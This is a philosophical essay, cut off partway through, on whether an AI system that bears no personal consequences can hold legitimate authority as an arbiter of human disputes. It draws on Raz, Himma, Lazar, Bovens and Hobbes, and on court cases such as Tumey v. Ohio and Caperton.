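# Can an Arbiter That Bears No Consequences Hold Legitimate Authority over Human Disputes?

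## What an arbiter is, and four kinds of consequences it might bear

An arbiter is anyone or anything to which people refer a dispute for settlement, such as a judge, an arbitrator, a mediator or, lately, an AI system. Legal systems generally want the arbiter to have nothing to gain from the result. A United States federal judge must withdraw on learning that he or she, a spouse or a minor child at home has a financial interest in one of the parties, and the statute counts any ownership, "however small". *Ethics. To recuse or not?* describes the case of Judge Barbier, who presided over a case involving Halliburton and Transocean while holding debentures, which are interest-bearing loans to companies. An appeals court let him stay on the case, but he would have had to withdraw if he had owned a single share in either company.

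In other parts of life, people prefer to rely on someone who has a stake in the outcome. Investors like a fund manager to keep her own savings in the fund, and people give less weight to advice from someone who will lose nothing if it turns out wrong. An adviser with nothing at risk may be careless, but a stake in the outcome may make an arbiter partial, like a judge who owns shares in a party. An arbiter should avoid both faults, and it is not obvious that any one arrangement guards against both.

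An AI system raises the difficulty in a pure form because it has no shares or relatives, and no job, savings or liberty to lose. For now such systems mostly assist human arbiters. More than 60 per cent of the 112 US federal judges who answered a survey in December 2025 had used an AI tool in their work, mainly for legal research, though only 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). Los Angeles judges are testing a tool that helps draft tentative rulings (LAist, *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, 2026). The American Arbitration Association has an AI arbitrator whose awards a human arbitrator reviews and issues (AAA-ICDR, 2025).

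### Adjudication, arbitration and mediation

Ways of settling a dispute with outside help differ in what the parties consent to and in what binds them afterwards.

In adjudication, the arbiter settles a dispute with a decision that binds the parties. A court does this without the defendant's consent. Arbitration is adjudication by agreement. The parties choose a private decision-maker, either in a contract they sign before any dispute or in an agreement they make after one begins. They consent to the process but not to the particular result, so neither can reject the award merely for having lost. Courts keep a limited power to set awards aside. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* (2026) reports a Canadian decision that did so because of overreliance on AI.

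A mediator helps the parties reach an agreement but does not decide the dispute. The agreement binds them only if they accept it, so either can walk away before signing. A careless or biased mediator can still do harm, for instance by talking the weaker party into a poor bargain, but cannot impose it.

What an arbiter has at stake therefore matters more when the parties did not choose the arbiter. Two companies that knowingly choose an arbitrator with nothing to lose have at least accepted the risk. A tenant whose landlord takes her to court did not agree to the arbiter, so if the arbiter lacks something that a rightful arbiter needs, consent cannot make up for it.

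### Authority, and the belief in it

Suppose the tenant loses and pays. She may pay because a bailiff will otherwise take her furniture, or because the judge's reasons have convinced her that she already owed the money. Or she may think the ruling is mistaken and expect no bailiff, but still accept that she ought to pay because the court has ruled. She is responding to authority only in the last case. Authority is the power to give people a duty by making a decision, as distinct from the power to force or persuade them.

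Philosophers draw the same line between practical and theoretical authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe something, whereas a practical authority's directive is a reason to do something. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour creates a duty to keep to it. Most theorists add that such duties are content-independent, meaning that they come from who issued the directive and do not depend on whether it is the best one available. Some political philosophers use "authority" to mean only that a state is justified in coercing people, whether or not those people have a duty to obey, and others use it to mean a right to rule that includes both the justification and the duty. A litigant who wants to know whether a ruling binds her is asking about the power to impose duties.

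An AI system could be very good at law and still have no authority of this kind. The American Arbitration Association also offers a Resolution Simulator, which Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) describes as producing a non-binding outcome from one party's submission. Even if its forecasts always came true, and a party would be foolish to ignore them, they would not oblige her to pay anyone.

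An arbiter has normative legitimacy if it in fact has the right to decide, and perceived legitimacy if people believe it does. Surveys and experiments can measure only the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the belief-based notion to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that every system of authority rests on a belief that lends prestige to the people exercising it. Some theorists don't separate the two kinds so sharply. David Beetham argued that a power relationship is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of their beliefs", where "their" refers to the people subject to it. On this view, legitimacy depends on what those people believe, but it is more than their opinion of whether the power is legitimate.

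Judge Mark Ciavarella of the juvenile court in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, had one kind of legitimacy without the other. Under his rule, students arrested for fighting in school were automatically placed away from home. Federal prosecutors later charged him and a fellow judge, Michael Conahan, with taking millions of dollars in kickbacks to place young offenders in for-profit detention centres, and the state's Supreme Court threw out thousands of juvenile convictions, as the Butler Eagle (2010) reported. A jury convicted Ciavarella of racketeering in 2011. While he was on the bench, the people around him accepted his authority. "Did we know then? No," a witness named Carroll told the state's inquiry, according to the Interbranch Commission on Juvenile Justice's *Final Report* (2010). That testimony is evidence about the professionals in and around the courtroom; families who watched their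 children leave in custody may have thought otherwise. But a judge taking money from the detention business had no right to decide whether a child went into detention, however many people in the courtroom believed he did.

### Four meanings of "bearing consequences"

People who say that an arbiter ought to bear consequences may mean quite different things, and an argument for one of them often doesn't support another.

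An *outcome stake* is a gain or loss that depends on which party wins. It can be as small as the single share that would have disqualified Judge Barbier or as large as Ciavarella's kickbacks. Disqualification rules exist to remove such stakes.

A *performance sanction* is a penalty for having decided badly, whichever party won. The lawyer Jeffrey Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, recalls the case of Anthony Kline, a California appeal judge who in 1997 wrote a dissent refusing to follow a precedent of the state's Supreme Court because he thought it "destructive of judicial institutions". The state's Commission on Judicial Performance opened disciplinary proceedings against him. Its complaint was about how he had judged, and would have been the same if his dissent had favored the other side. In practice, a performance sanction can turn into an outcome stake.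 If a ministry can dismiss judges for bad rulings and is often a party in their courts, judges will soon learn that ruling against it can put their jobs at risk.

*Reciprocal exposure* means being liable to judgment oneself, under the same rules and process, regardless of how well one handles a particular case. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) make it a requirement of democratic equality: the people who decide should be open to the impact of such decisions, so that judge and judged could in principle change places. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be tried themselves. Judges are exposed too, and Ciavarella himself became a defendant.

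*Moral burden* means understanding and feeling the seriousness of what one decides about another person. A judge who lies awake over a sentence bears it, even if she loses no money, faces no discipline and never stands trial. Ehrlich's similar notion of judicial conscience is the capacity to see that a legally correct result is nonetheless unacceptable, and to look for a lawful way around it. Institutions can penalise or expose an arbiter, but they cannot impose moral burden and can only choose people who seem likely to feel it.

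The table applies the four meanings to four arbiters. The arbitrator and the village elder are general types, and real ones will vary. I use "village elder" to mean a respected, unsalaried resident who settles quarrels among neighbours by custom rather than statute.

| Arbiter | Outcome stake | Performance sanction | Reciprocal exposure | Moral burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried judge | None; a judge who has one must withdraw | Weak: reversal on appeal, discipline in unusual cases | Yes, as a citizen under the same law | Possible, and widely expected |
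| Party-paid arbitrator | None in the fee itself, but a wish for repeat business may favour regular customers | Moderate: fewer future appointments | Partial: subject to the same law, though perhaps never a party to an arbitration | Possible, and widely expected |
| Village elder | Often some, through kin, land or friendship | Strong: loss of standing among neighbours | Strong: the same customs govern the elder's own quarrels | Possible, and sharpened by living beside the loser |
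| AI system | None of its own, though its maker may have one | None that clearly costs the system anything | None | No clear claim |

Of the four arbiters, the elder bears the most consequences and is the least detached. People may accept the elder's ruling because the elder knows the parties or is related to them, though either tie would disqualify a judge.

The judge's row is awkward for anyone who thinks an arbiter must have something to lose. By design, a salaried judge earns the same whoever wins. A poor ruling usually has little effect on the judge either. An appeal court may overturn it, which can hurt the judge's pride and perhaps chances of promotion, but the losing party normally cannot sue. *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that a US federal court upheld this immunity even for a judge accused of handing an entire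 ruling to AI. Kline's case shows that a judge can be disciplined for a legal opinion, but Kline had openly refused to follow binding precedent, which is very different from making an honest mistake. So if the lack of an outcome stake is what is wrong with an AI arbiter, it is also wrong with judges. Anyone who objects that an AI faces no performance sanctions has to explain why the weak ones judges face are enough. Judges and AI arbiters differ more clearly in reciprocal exposure and moral burden.

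For an AI system, none of the four entries can simply be left blank. The system gains nothing when one party wins, but its developer might, if the developer or one of its customers is involved in the case. Ehrlich considers AI structurally more disinterested than human judges, but accepts that training data and developers' design choices can bias it in other ways. He notes that Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, trains on Musk's posts and might therefore analyse a legal question differently from Google's Gemini.

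An AI arbiter may not be able to bear performance sanctions, the penalties for deciding badly, because a penalty has to be bad for the one who receives it. A court can stop using the system, and its maker can retrain it, which may improve later rulings more reliably than a reprimand improves a judge's. But nobody has established that withdrawal or retraining is bad for the system, and the financial loss falls on the company. This may not matter much if sanctions are only meant to improve decisions, but retraining is not enough if whoever wronged a litigant ought to suffer for it.

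Reciprocal exposure is the easiest entry to fill in, since no court tries AI systems for crimes or hears claims against them as parties. Moral burden is the hardest, because the answer depends on unsettled views about what experience requires. Ehrlich states flatly that AI "does not experience moral discomfort" but offers no argument for it. A language model can write that a criminal sentence troubles it, but a novelist can write the same of a character, so the words alone do not show that the model is troubled. "No clear claim" therefore seems a fairer entry than a firm no.

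### Accountability

People most often use the word "accountable" here, and it can cover all four kinds of consequence at once. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the term had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist, and it need not be the actor's employer.

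The definition excludes merely publishing information, because nobody in particular has to examine it. A court that released the full working notes of its AI system would be transparent but not yet accountable. The definition also excludes consulting the public beforehand, since accounting for conduct comes after the fact. Scholars have disagreed over whether it should include the threat of consequences, and some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes the threat because he thinks the possibility of sanctions separates giving an account from volunteering information, even if the forum never imposes any. He prefers the broader word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman may have no power to punish and still obtain redress, and because forums sometimes reward.

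A trial judge fits this description well enough. She must give reasons for her decision, and an appeal court examines those reasons and may reverse her. This relation overlaps with performance sanctions but is wider, because it includes the duty to explain. If judges were picked by lottery and lost pay whenever an appeal went against them, the system would penalise bad decisions without requiring anyone to justify them.

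An AI system can meet some of the conditions. It can give reasons on request and answer repeated questions about them, although its answers may not describe how it reached its decision. The conditions it has trouble meeting are the obligation to explain, which presupposes something capable of owing an explanation, and the possibility of facing consequences. Bovens's framework leaves two ways to fill this gap. First, the actor can be an organisation, so the court that deploys the system, or the company that builds it, could be the one that must explain and may suffer consequences. Second, Bovens counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences. An appeal court that struck down an AI system's ruling would be using that power, and the losing party would have a remedy even though the system had lost nothing by its mistake.

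## What gives anyone the right to decide: service, consent and public procedure

A court that strikes down a bad ruling gives the losing party a remedy, but that does not explain why she has a duty to obey a ruling that stands. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz describes the difficulty as justifying "subjecting one's will to that of another". Some theories try to justify this by the good an authority does for the people it directs, others by those people's consent, and others by the public procedure behind the decision. If an arbiter must have something at stake, we would expect at least one of these theories to require it.

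### Raz's arbitrator

Raz called his answer the service conception, because under it a decision-maker has authority only by helping people act on reasons they already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, describes it as the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority. Raz illustrates it with two people who refer a dispute to an arbitrator, as Rondel (2012) recounts in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*. To add some detail to the example, suppose a builder wants $10,000 for repairing a roof. The homeowner says it still leaks and she owes him only $4,000. The arbitrator awards him $7,000.

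According to Raz's *dependence thesis*, a directive should rest on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The arbitrator should therefore consider reasons such as the contract, the state of the roof and the cost of repairing it, and the award is meant to "sum them up and to reflect their outcome". An arbitrator who favoured the builder in the hope of more work from him would be acting on a reason irrelevant to what the homeowner owes. A stake in the outcome therefore gives the arbiter a motive to violate a condition of authority, and is not itself such a condition.

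Under the *pre-emption thesis*, the homeowner may not weigh the award against her own view of the leak and pay $5,500. The arbitrator has already taken the leak into account, so she would be counting it twice. The award replaces only the reasons it was meant to sum up. If the homeowner discovers that the builder bribed the arbitrator, she can act on that, because the bribe was never one of the matters referred for decision.

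Neither thesis explains why this arbitrator, or anyone else, should have such a power over her. Raz's explanation is the *normal justification thesis*. A person normally has authority over someone if she would comply better with the reasons that apply to her by accepting his directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Raz gives the example of an investor who knows that a financial expert reaches the right decision in 20 per cent more cases than he does.

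Obeying such a person can be better than merely listening to them. Suppose a homeowner judging alone is right about whether a bill is due 60 times in 100, an arbitrator is right 80 times, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 44 cases, and the arbitrator will be right in 32 of them. If the homeowner always follows the award, she does the right thing 80 times. If she overrules it on a hunch, she is more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

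If an AI system replaces the arbitrator and is right 90 times in 100, the normal justification thesis applies as before, because it depends on how well the homeowner would do by obeying, not on what the arbiter gains, loses or feels. Raz requires "honest belief" of an authority, and an AI system may not have beliefs, but he requires it only as a necessary means to sound decisions. If a machine can reach sound decisions without it, that reason does not apply.

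An AI system may have more trouble satisfying the dependence thesis. In Kirby's wording, a directive must come from the authority's own attempt to assess and weigh the relevant reasons. A system could predict awards accurately from the fact that homeowners in a certain postcode usually lose, but a homeowner's postcode is not a reason to make them pay the builder. A system that read the contract, examined photographs of the roof and worked out the cost of a proper repair would come much closer to meeting the requirement. People may disagree about whether it was really weighing reasons, but giving it something to lose would not settle that disagreement.

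In 2006 Raz refined his account by arguing that an authority must be knowable to its subjects, because people can't reliably benefit from following an arbiter if their belief in its competence is haphazard. The homeowner cannot watch the arbitrator think, but she may know that he trained as a surveyor, that his past awards have held up, and that he would have lost work if they had not. His stake is relevant because his fear of losing work is some evidence that he took care. For an AI system she would need different evidence, such as its record on old disputes whose right answers are now known.

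Kirby finds Raz unclear about whether subjects must actually believe that an authority meets his conditions. If they must believe this, obeying is compatible with relying on one's own judgment, because people still judge for themselves whom to obey. If they don't have to, a government with true views about how to live can have authority over citizens who reject those views. Raz wanted both results, but Kirby argues that he has to choose. An excellent AI arbiter that litigants had no good grounds for trusting would lack authority on the first reading and might have it on the second.

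Raz's *independence condition* also limits authority to matters on which acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. People partly create what is valuable in their lives by choosing their projects and relationships, and they lose something if a wiser person chooses for them. A couple who disagree about whether to move abroad may therefore have good reason to refuse every arbiter, though a mediator could still help, since the couple would still make the decision. The same can hardly be said of a dispute over the price of a roof repair. Where deciding for oneself is more important, the condition excludes human arbiters as well as AI systems, whatever either has at stake.

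### Being right and having a right to command

Several critics accept that people sometimes do better by following someone else's directions but deny that this gives the other person a right to their obedience. Stephen Darwall's counterexample to the normal justification thesis, which McBride (2011) examines in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, is a man saving for retirement. He would provide for himself better if he followed a financial expert's directions, and he has no sufficient reason not to. The thesis therefore seems to make her an authority over him. Yet if he ignored her, he would only be unwise and would not be violating a duty to obey her.

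Raz agreed that the expert has no practical authority but denied that his theory implied she did. Once the man believes her, he knows as well as she does which fund to choose, so treating her word as an order no longer helps him choose better. Raz thought this reasoning does not apply when the right course depends on the instruction itself, as when someone must coordinate people's behaviour or make a vague boundary definite.

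The reply implies that accuracy cannot justify an arbiter's authority in the disputes where the parties need an authority. Suppose that every competent surveyor would value the repair at $7,000. An arbitrator who announced that figure would be informing the parties of what they owed, and once they believed it they would need no authority. An AI system that did the same would resemble the American Arbitration Association's non-binding simulator. But often no fact settles whether a leak justifies a deduction of $2,500 or $3,500, and the parties need someone to choose a figure. In those cases the arbiter's decision does create the duty, but the arbiter cannot have earned the power to make it by being more accurate, since no figure in the range is more accurate than the rest. A biased arbiter could also choose the builder's end of the range every time without making a provable mistake.

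Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, imagines a director, A, who never errs about what morality requires and only ever directs people to do it. People ought to do what A directs, but they already had that duty, and A's direction adds nothing to it. David Estlund makes a related argument against rule by experts. Himma adds that even a clear duty does not entitle just anyone to enforce it. A 16-year-old may have a duty to behave, but in many cases only her parents may punish her for failing. An infallible AI system would likewise need more than accuracy to be entitled to send bailiffs to the homeowner's door.

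Himma also doubts that people need to surrender their judgment to benefit from someone else's. A patient who can benefit from her doctor's knowledge by giving his opinion great weight has no reason to treat it as final. The homeowner is right in 12 of the 44 cases in which she and the arbitrator disagree. If she could recognise six of those 12, and wrongly overruled the arbitrator in only three other cases, she would act rightly 83 times in 100 instead of 80. Whether pre-emption serves her better therefore depends on how well she can spot the arbitrator's errors. Himma admits that this is an empirical question, and that he is tempted to think people are not often able to second-guess authority competently.

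His suggestion suits medicine better than disputes. A patient who gives her doctor's opinion great weight and then overrules it has made a decision. If the homeowner and the builder each give the award great weight and then overrule it in their own favour, their dispute remains unsettled. They are also poor judges of when to make an exception, since each has money at stake. The parties therefore have a reason to treat a ruling as final that doesn't depend on the arbiter's superior insight, but this reason doesn't establish whose ruling should be final.

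Himma's more elaborate example compares two countries. Officials in Coercia enact exactly the laws that reason requires, but they despise their subjects as an inferior race, ignore their views and rule them against their will. Officials in Consentia are no wiser than anyone else, but the citizens elect them, can remove them and get a genuine hearing. Under the normal justification thesis, Coercia is legitimate, but the thesis doesn't settle whether Consentia is. Himma thinks Consentia has the better claim. Much of the revulsion Coercia provokes must come from its officials' racism, though, which an AI arbiter need not share. A closer comparison would be a flawless system that bore no one ill will but couldn't receive complaints. Himma would reject that too, since he thinks a regime with no procedure for addressing grievances falls well short of legitimacy, however reliable its judgment. He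 also complains that a reliable state could regulate even its citizens' sex lives, but this objection has less force once the independence condition applies.

Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, builds on Raz but argues that the standing to give commands needs its own justification, apart from whether obeying is rational. A stranger who orders a smoker in the street to stop may be right about the dangers of smoking, but the smoker can still fairly ask what entitles him to give the order. Adams sets four conditions on authority: duty, precedence, acceptance and trustworthiness. A requirement that the arbiter have a stake in the outcome fits most naturally under trustworthiness, because anyone who defers to a command becomes vulnerable to the person who gave it, as a soldier does when ordered into battle. A homeowner may find it easier to trust an arbitrator who would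 suffer for cheating her. But people can be trustworthy without such a threat, and someone who behaves well only because of it is arguably not trustworthy.

Another view would exclude AI systems on different grounds. In *The Nature of Authority*, Himma (2024) argues that authoritative directives come from personal and rationally competent beings. If an AI system is not a person, then on this view it cannot issue such directives, however accurate it is. A human arbitrator with nothing to lose would pass this test, because it concerns what kind of being the arbiter is and not what the arbiter has at stake.

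### What agreeing to arbitrate transfers

The builder and the homeowner can say more simply that the award binds them because they agreed it would. Consent plainly changes what people may do to one another. For example, someone invited into a house is not trespassing. Himma thinks it is harder to take on a duty by consent than to give permission. A man promises to meet a woman at the library, but she says she doesn't believe him and walks out. Himma argues that the promise never binds him because she did not accept it.

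An agreement to arbitrate has the acceptance that this promise lacked. The builder agrees to abide by the award because the homeowner does, and each relies on the other. Himma observes that if a person's duty to obey depends entirely on her own consent, she can end it by changing her mind. If the homeowner did that after seeing the award, she would wrong the builder, who kept his side of the bargain. She therefore owes it to the builder to pay. The arbitrator has power over her because she and the builder created it, and only within the terms they set.

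Authority that comes from consent requires very little of the arbiter. Two adults who understand what they are agreeing to can settle the last $3,000 by tossing a coin, and the loser ought to pay, even though the toss involves no knowledge of roofs and the coin bears no consequences. By the same reasoning, they can agree to be bound by an AI system's decision. Consent is the easiest way for such a system to come to decide disputes between people who want it to.

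Raz thought consent much less important. As Kirby explains, Raz accepted that consent could make an authority legitimate if it otherwise fell just short of his conditions, but denied that it could generally replace them. He also held that promises bind because promising gives people more control over their lives. Together, these views suggest that the loser of the coin toss must pay because of the promise, and that the coin has no authority. An AI arbiter might likewise settle thousands of disputes between willing parties, each of whom ought to comply, without having the kind of authority Raz described.

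However, people can transfer only their own rights. The homeowner cannot agree to arbitration on behalf of a neighbour whose wall the leak has damaged. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, similarly points out that when users of digital platforms share data about themselves, companies can draw conclusions about people who never agreed to share theirs. Consent also covers only what a person knew about. Parties who chose a surveyor for her judgment have not thereby agreed to let her pass the file to a machine and sign whatever comes back.

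The transfer becomes doubtful when one side writes the terms and the other can only accept them. A telephone company's standard contract, for example, might send every complaint to an AI arbiter that the company has selected. The customer ticks a box, probably without reading the clause, and if the other companies use the same clause, she cannot avoid it by switching. Lazar, writing about platforms' terms and conditions, argues that consent has moral effect only if a person had a reasonable alternative. He thinks giving up digital life altogether is too great a sacrifice to count as one. A telephone is about as hard to do without, so his argument applies to the customer's contract too.

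Adding one better competitor would not fully solve the problem. Lazar points out that a platform with capricious rules could then claim that its users had chosen them, but only because a rival had paid to govern its own platform conscientiously. The careless platform would benefit from the careful one's efforts, which is unfair and also gives every firm a reason to leave conscientious governance to others. The telephone company could make the same claim if a competitor paid for proper hearings.

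Real choice can give an arbiter something to lose. If the builder and the homeowner can each refuse to use the same arbitrator again, he has a reason to convince both that he is fair. Under the telephone contract only the company chooses, so an arbiter who wants more work will try to please the company. The firm that supplies an AI arbiter has the same incentive, even if the system itself has nothing to gain. The prospect of future work protects the weaker party only if she has some say in who gets it.

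### Power that people can check

A tenant sued by her landlord has usually not agreed to the court's authority, yet most people think the court can bind her. Democratic theories base the court's right to do so on a procedure in which she counts as an equal. Rondel argues that Raz's service conception cannot account for this, because it makes a government's authority depend on producing sound decisions, and democracies do not reliably produce the soundest ones. Voters with a systematic prejudice can do worse than chance. Democracy gives everyone an equal say, whereas expertise by its nature belongs to a few.

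In public-reason theories, legitimacy depends on how officials can justify their use of power. John Rawls held that citizens must reasonably be able to endorse the basic terms of their constitution in the light of principles acceptable to all of them (summarised in Brinkmann 2023, *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*). On this view, a judge should be able to defend a ruling without appealing to, say, a religious doctrine that the tenant rejects. An equal vote and shareable reasons are both worth having whether or not the judge has anything to lose, and an AI system could produce a ruling that rests on such reasons.

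Lazar develops an account of this public kind for computer systems. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. Besides using power wisely, its holders need proper authority, by which he means a right to exercise power that comes from the authorisation of the people subject to it, typically through democratic processes. They must also follow a legitimate procedure: keep within set limits, apply known rules consistently, show people the evidence against them and let them answer it, and face challenge and eventual replacement. Lazar restores equality through this collective control, and does not share Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's requirement that judge and judged could change places.

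Lazar derives a publicity requirement from these conditions. The people who authorise a power must be able to determine that its holders are using it legitimately and with proper authority. People cannot hold officials to the rules if they cannot tell whether the officials are following them. Authorising someone to act in secret also resembles consenting to something without knowing what it is. Lazar imagines a town whose computer picks 1,000 litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. One of them then orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. The constable was selected but cannot prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority.

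The requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, even for an opaque AI arbiter, which would seem to be in the constables' position. Lazar thinks that officials owe their explanations mainly to the political community, and that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to follow them, but he doesn't demand a tailored account of every calculation. Citizens need to be able to find out which rules a system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the input would reverse the result and who was responsible for deploying it. In Australia's "Robodebt" affair, an automated system sent out thousands of demands for the repayment of welfare benefits. An explanation of its decisions, which nobody needed to understand a neural network to follow, showed that it had wrongly averaged people's incomes under a rule it should not have applied.

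Human judges are opaque too, and their stated reasons may be rationalisations. Lazar answers that an institution can show what procedure it followed and what evidence it used without examining anyone's private motives. This argument applies equally to AI systems, since a court could explain a system's decisions in the same way without a full account of its inner workings.

Another objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would take a drug that works for unknown reasons over a worse one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that researchers can test a drug in trials, that patients in a good health system have grounds for trusting their doctors, and that doctor and patient want the same thing. Those who wield power through computer systems often can't claim any of this.

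A stake might give an arbiter interests in common with the parties, who would then have less need to examine how it reaches decisions. At most, it could share both sides' interest in a fair hearing, since a landlord and a tenant in dispute want opposite results. A human official who may be challenged and replaced has some reason to care about a fair hearing, if only to keep the job, but when an AI system decides, the people who could lose their jobs are the officials who deployed it.

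### Legitimacy that nobody can see

Brinkmann denies that legitimacy has to be knowable. He begins with Anthony, whose government conscripts him to fight in a war that is just for reasons only its leaders know. Brinkmann concedes that this seems troubling but argues against building a general theory on it. His main argument starts from the premise that extreme injustice makes any scheme of power illegitimate. Injustice can go unnoticed. For example, a working-class student of colour drops out of an elite college after tutors and classmates subtly discriminate against him. The dean sees only tough teaching and banter, and the student himself may decide that he lacked talent. Extreme injustice can go unnoticed too. Some people of ordinary ability who lived in societies based on slavery did not notice that it was unjust. Some power must therefore be illegitimate even though such people are in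 no position to find out.

Brinkmann's example raises a difficulty for Lazar, though it does not directly refute him. He claims that power is legitimate only if people can establish that it is, which allows for much illegitimate power that no one has detected. But a dean who would think his college fair whether or not it was does not *know* that it is fair, even when it is. If citizens would likewise believe an AI arbiter unbiased whatever it did, they cannot know that it is unbiased, and under the publicity requirement it would lack legitimacy even if it had never been biased. Lazar can accept that result, or he can answer that someone better placed may do the checking. He already allows officials to explain sensitive systems to the public's representatives instead of to everyone.

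Brinkmann's second argument is that people use the idea of legitimacy to criticise existing arrangements, including those whose faults most members of a society cannot see. If illegitimacy had to be visible to everybody, radical critics could never be right about faults that others cannot yet see. Fabienne Peter had argued that legitimacy mainly serves to settle what people should do, and that it can't do this if nobody can judge whether a decision is legitimate. Brinkmann replies that settling what people should do is only one of several functions legitimacy can have.

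That may be true of a housing policy or a whole government, but a court exists mostly to settle what people should do. If neither the landlord nor the tenant can find out whether a ruling binds them, their original dispute remains and they have a new one about the ruling. Lazar also treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, so an arbiter that citizens can only partly check may have some legitimacy. For adjudication, his requirement seems sound if it means that someone independent must be able to check the arbiter, but too strong if it means that every litigant must be able to.

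None of these theories requires an arbiter to have a personal stake, though a stake can help to show or secure what they do require. A reputation at risk can be evidence of the reliability that Raz requires, an arbiter's dependence on both parties for future business can help to protect their choice, and the prospect of removal can keep an official answerable to the public. An AI arbiter's lack of a stake therefore does not disqualify it. But depending on where its defenders think its authority comes from, they have to show by some other means that it is reliable, that the parties could really have refused it, or that somebody answers for what it does.

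## The case for an arbiter with nothing at stake

Some writers think an arbiter's lack of a stake is an advantage and needs nothing to make up for it. They can appeal to the old legal rule that nobody may judge his own cause. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes included it among his laws of nature, the rules that people who want peace have reason to follow. He argued that two people who disagree about what one owes the other will stay in conflict unless they submit to a third person's judgment. Neither can be the judge, because everyone presumably acts for his own benefit. Even if one were perfectly fair, the other would have an equal claim to be the judge, and the quarrel would continue.

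Hobbes applied the same reasoning to outsiders. He argued that nobody should serve as arbitrator who would get more profit, honour or pleasure from one side's victory than from the other's. Such a person has taken a bribe, even if he could not avoid it, and no one can be obliged to trust him. The parties therefore have no obligation to accept an arbiter with a stake in the outcome, whether or not he rules well. Including honour and pleasure makes the test very hard for human beings to pass, because a judge who has sold her shares still can't easily stop herself enjoying the defeat of a litigant whose politics she hates.

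Hobbes's rule covers only stakes in the outcome. It gives no reason to protect an arbiter from penalties for careless work or from standing trial like anyone else. The case for an arbiter with nothing at stake depends on the further claim that any consequence an arbiter cares about gives somebody a way to influence the ruling. A ministry, for example, can influence judges it has the power to dismiss, but nobody can use rewards or threats to influence an arbiter that has no hopes or fears.

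### Twelve dollars and three million

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) shows how small a disqualifying stake can be. During Prohibition, Ohio let village mayors try liquor offences from anywhere in their county, without a jury. The mayor of North College Hill convicted a man named Tumey of possessing liquor in another village, fined him $100 and ordered him jailed until he paid the fine and costs. At the prisoners' credit of 60 cents a day, the fine alone would have taken 167 days to work off. The costs included $12 for the mayor, which he would not have received if he had acquitted Tumey. In about seven months of 1923, these fees earned him $696.35 on top of his salary.

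Ohio's lawyers argued that such fees were customary and too small to sway a judge. The Court found no such custom in English common law, which was strict about even tiny interests. An order by two justices of the peace to remove a pauper from a parish was invalid if one of them lived there, because that justice paid the local tax that supported the poor. Chief Justice Taft accepted that some mayors would never let $12 affect a verdict. But he held that a procedure denies due process if it would tempt "the average man as a judge" to favour conviction. Tumey therefore did not have to prove that Pugh had convicted him for the money.

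The Court's second objection was to the village's financial interest, since a judge can be disqualified by what his institution stands to gain. The village kept part of the fines, and the mayor was responsible for its finances. When a majority of the voters signed a petition against the arrangement, Pugh replied that he would keep the "Liquor Court" going if the village needed the money. A year later, in *Dugan v. Ohio*, the Court allowed the mayor of Xenia to try a similar case because he drew a fixed salary, received no fees and left a manager to run the city. But in *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972) it disqualified another Ohio mayor, although he kept none of the fines himself, because they supplied a large part of his village's revenue.

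In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a judge should have withdrawn from a case even though he had no financial stake in the result. A jury had awarded Hugh Caperton $50 million against Massey, a coal company, for fraud and for interfering with his contracts. Before the appeal reached West Virginia's highest court, Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win a seat on it, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin won, refused to withdraw and joined a 3–2 majority that overturned the verdict. In the majority opinion, which Ballotpedia's *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co* quotes, Justice Kennedy compared choosing the judge in your own case to judging it yourself.

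When the case went back to West Virginia, the state court overturned the verdict again, this time without Benjamin, as the Constitutional Accountability Center reported. His earlier vote may well have been honest, but neither Caperton nor anyone else could find out. Defenders of AI arbiters can say that an AI never puts a litigant in that position, because it feels no gratitude and has no election to win.

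### Disinterest in moral judgment

Some moral philosophers go further than the courts and treat disinterest as part of what makes a moral judgment sound. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith observed that a man would lie awake if he expected to lose his little finger the next day, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Yet the same man would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those people to save his finger. Smith thought this was because people correct for self-love by imagining how an impartial spectator, with no stake in the matter, would regard their conduct.

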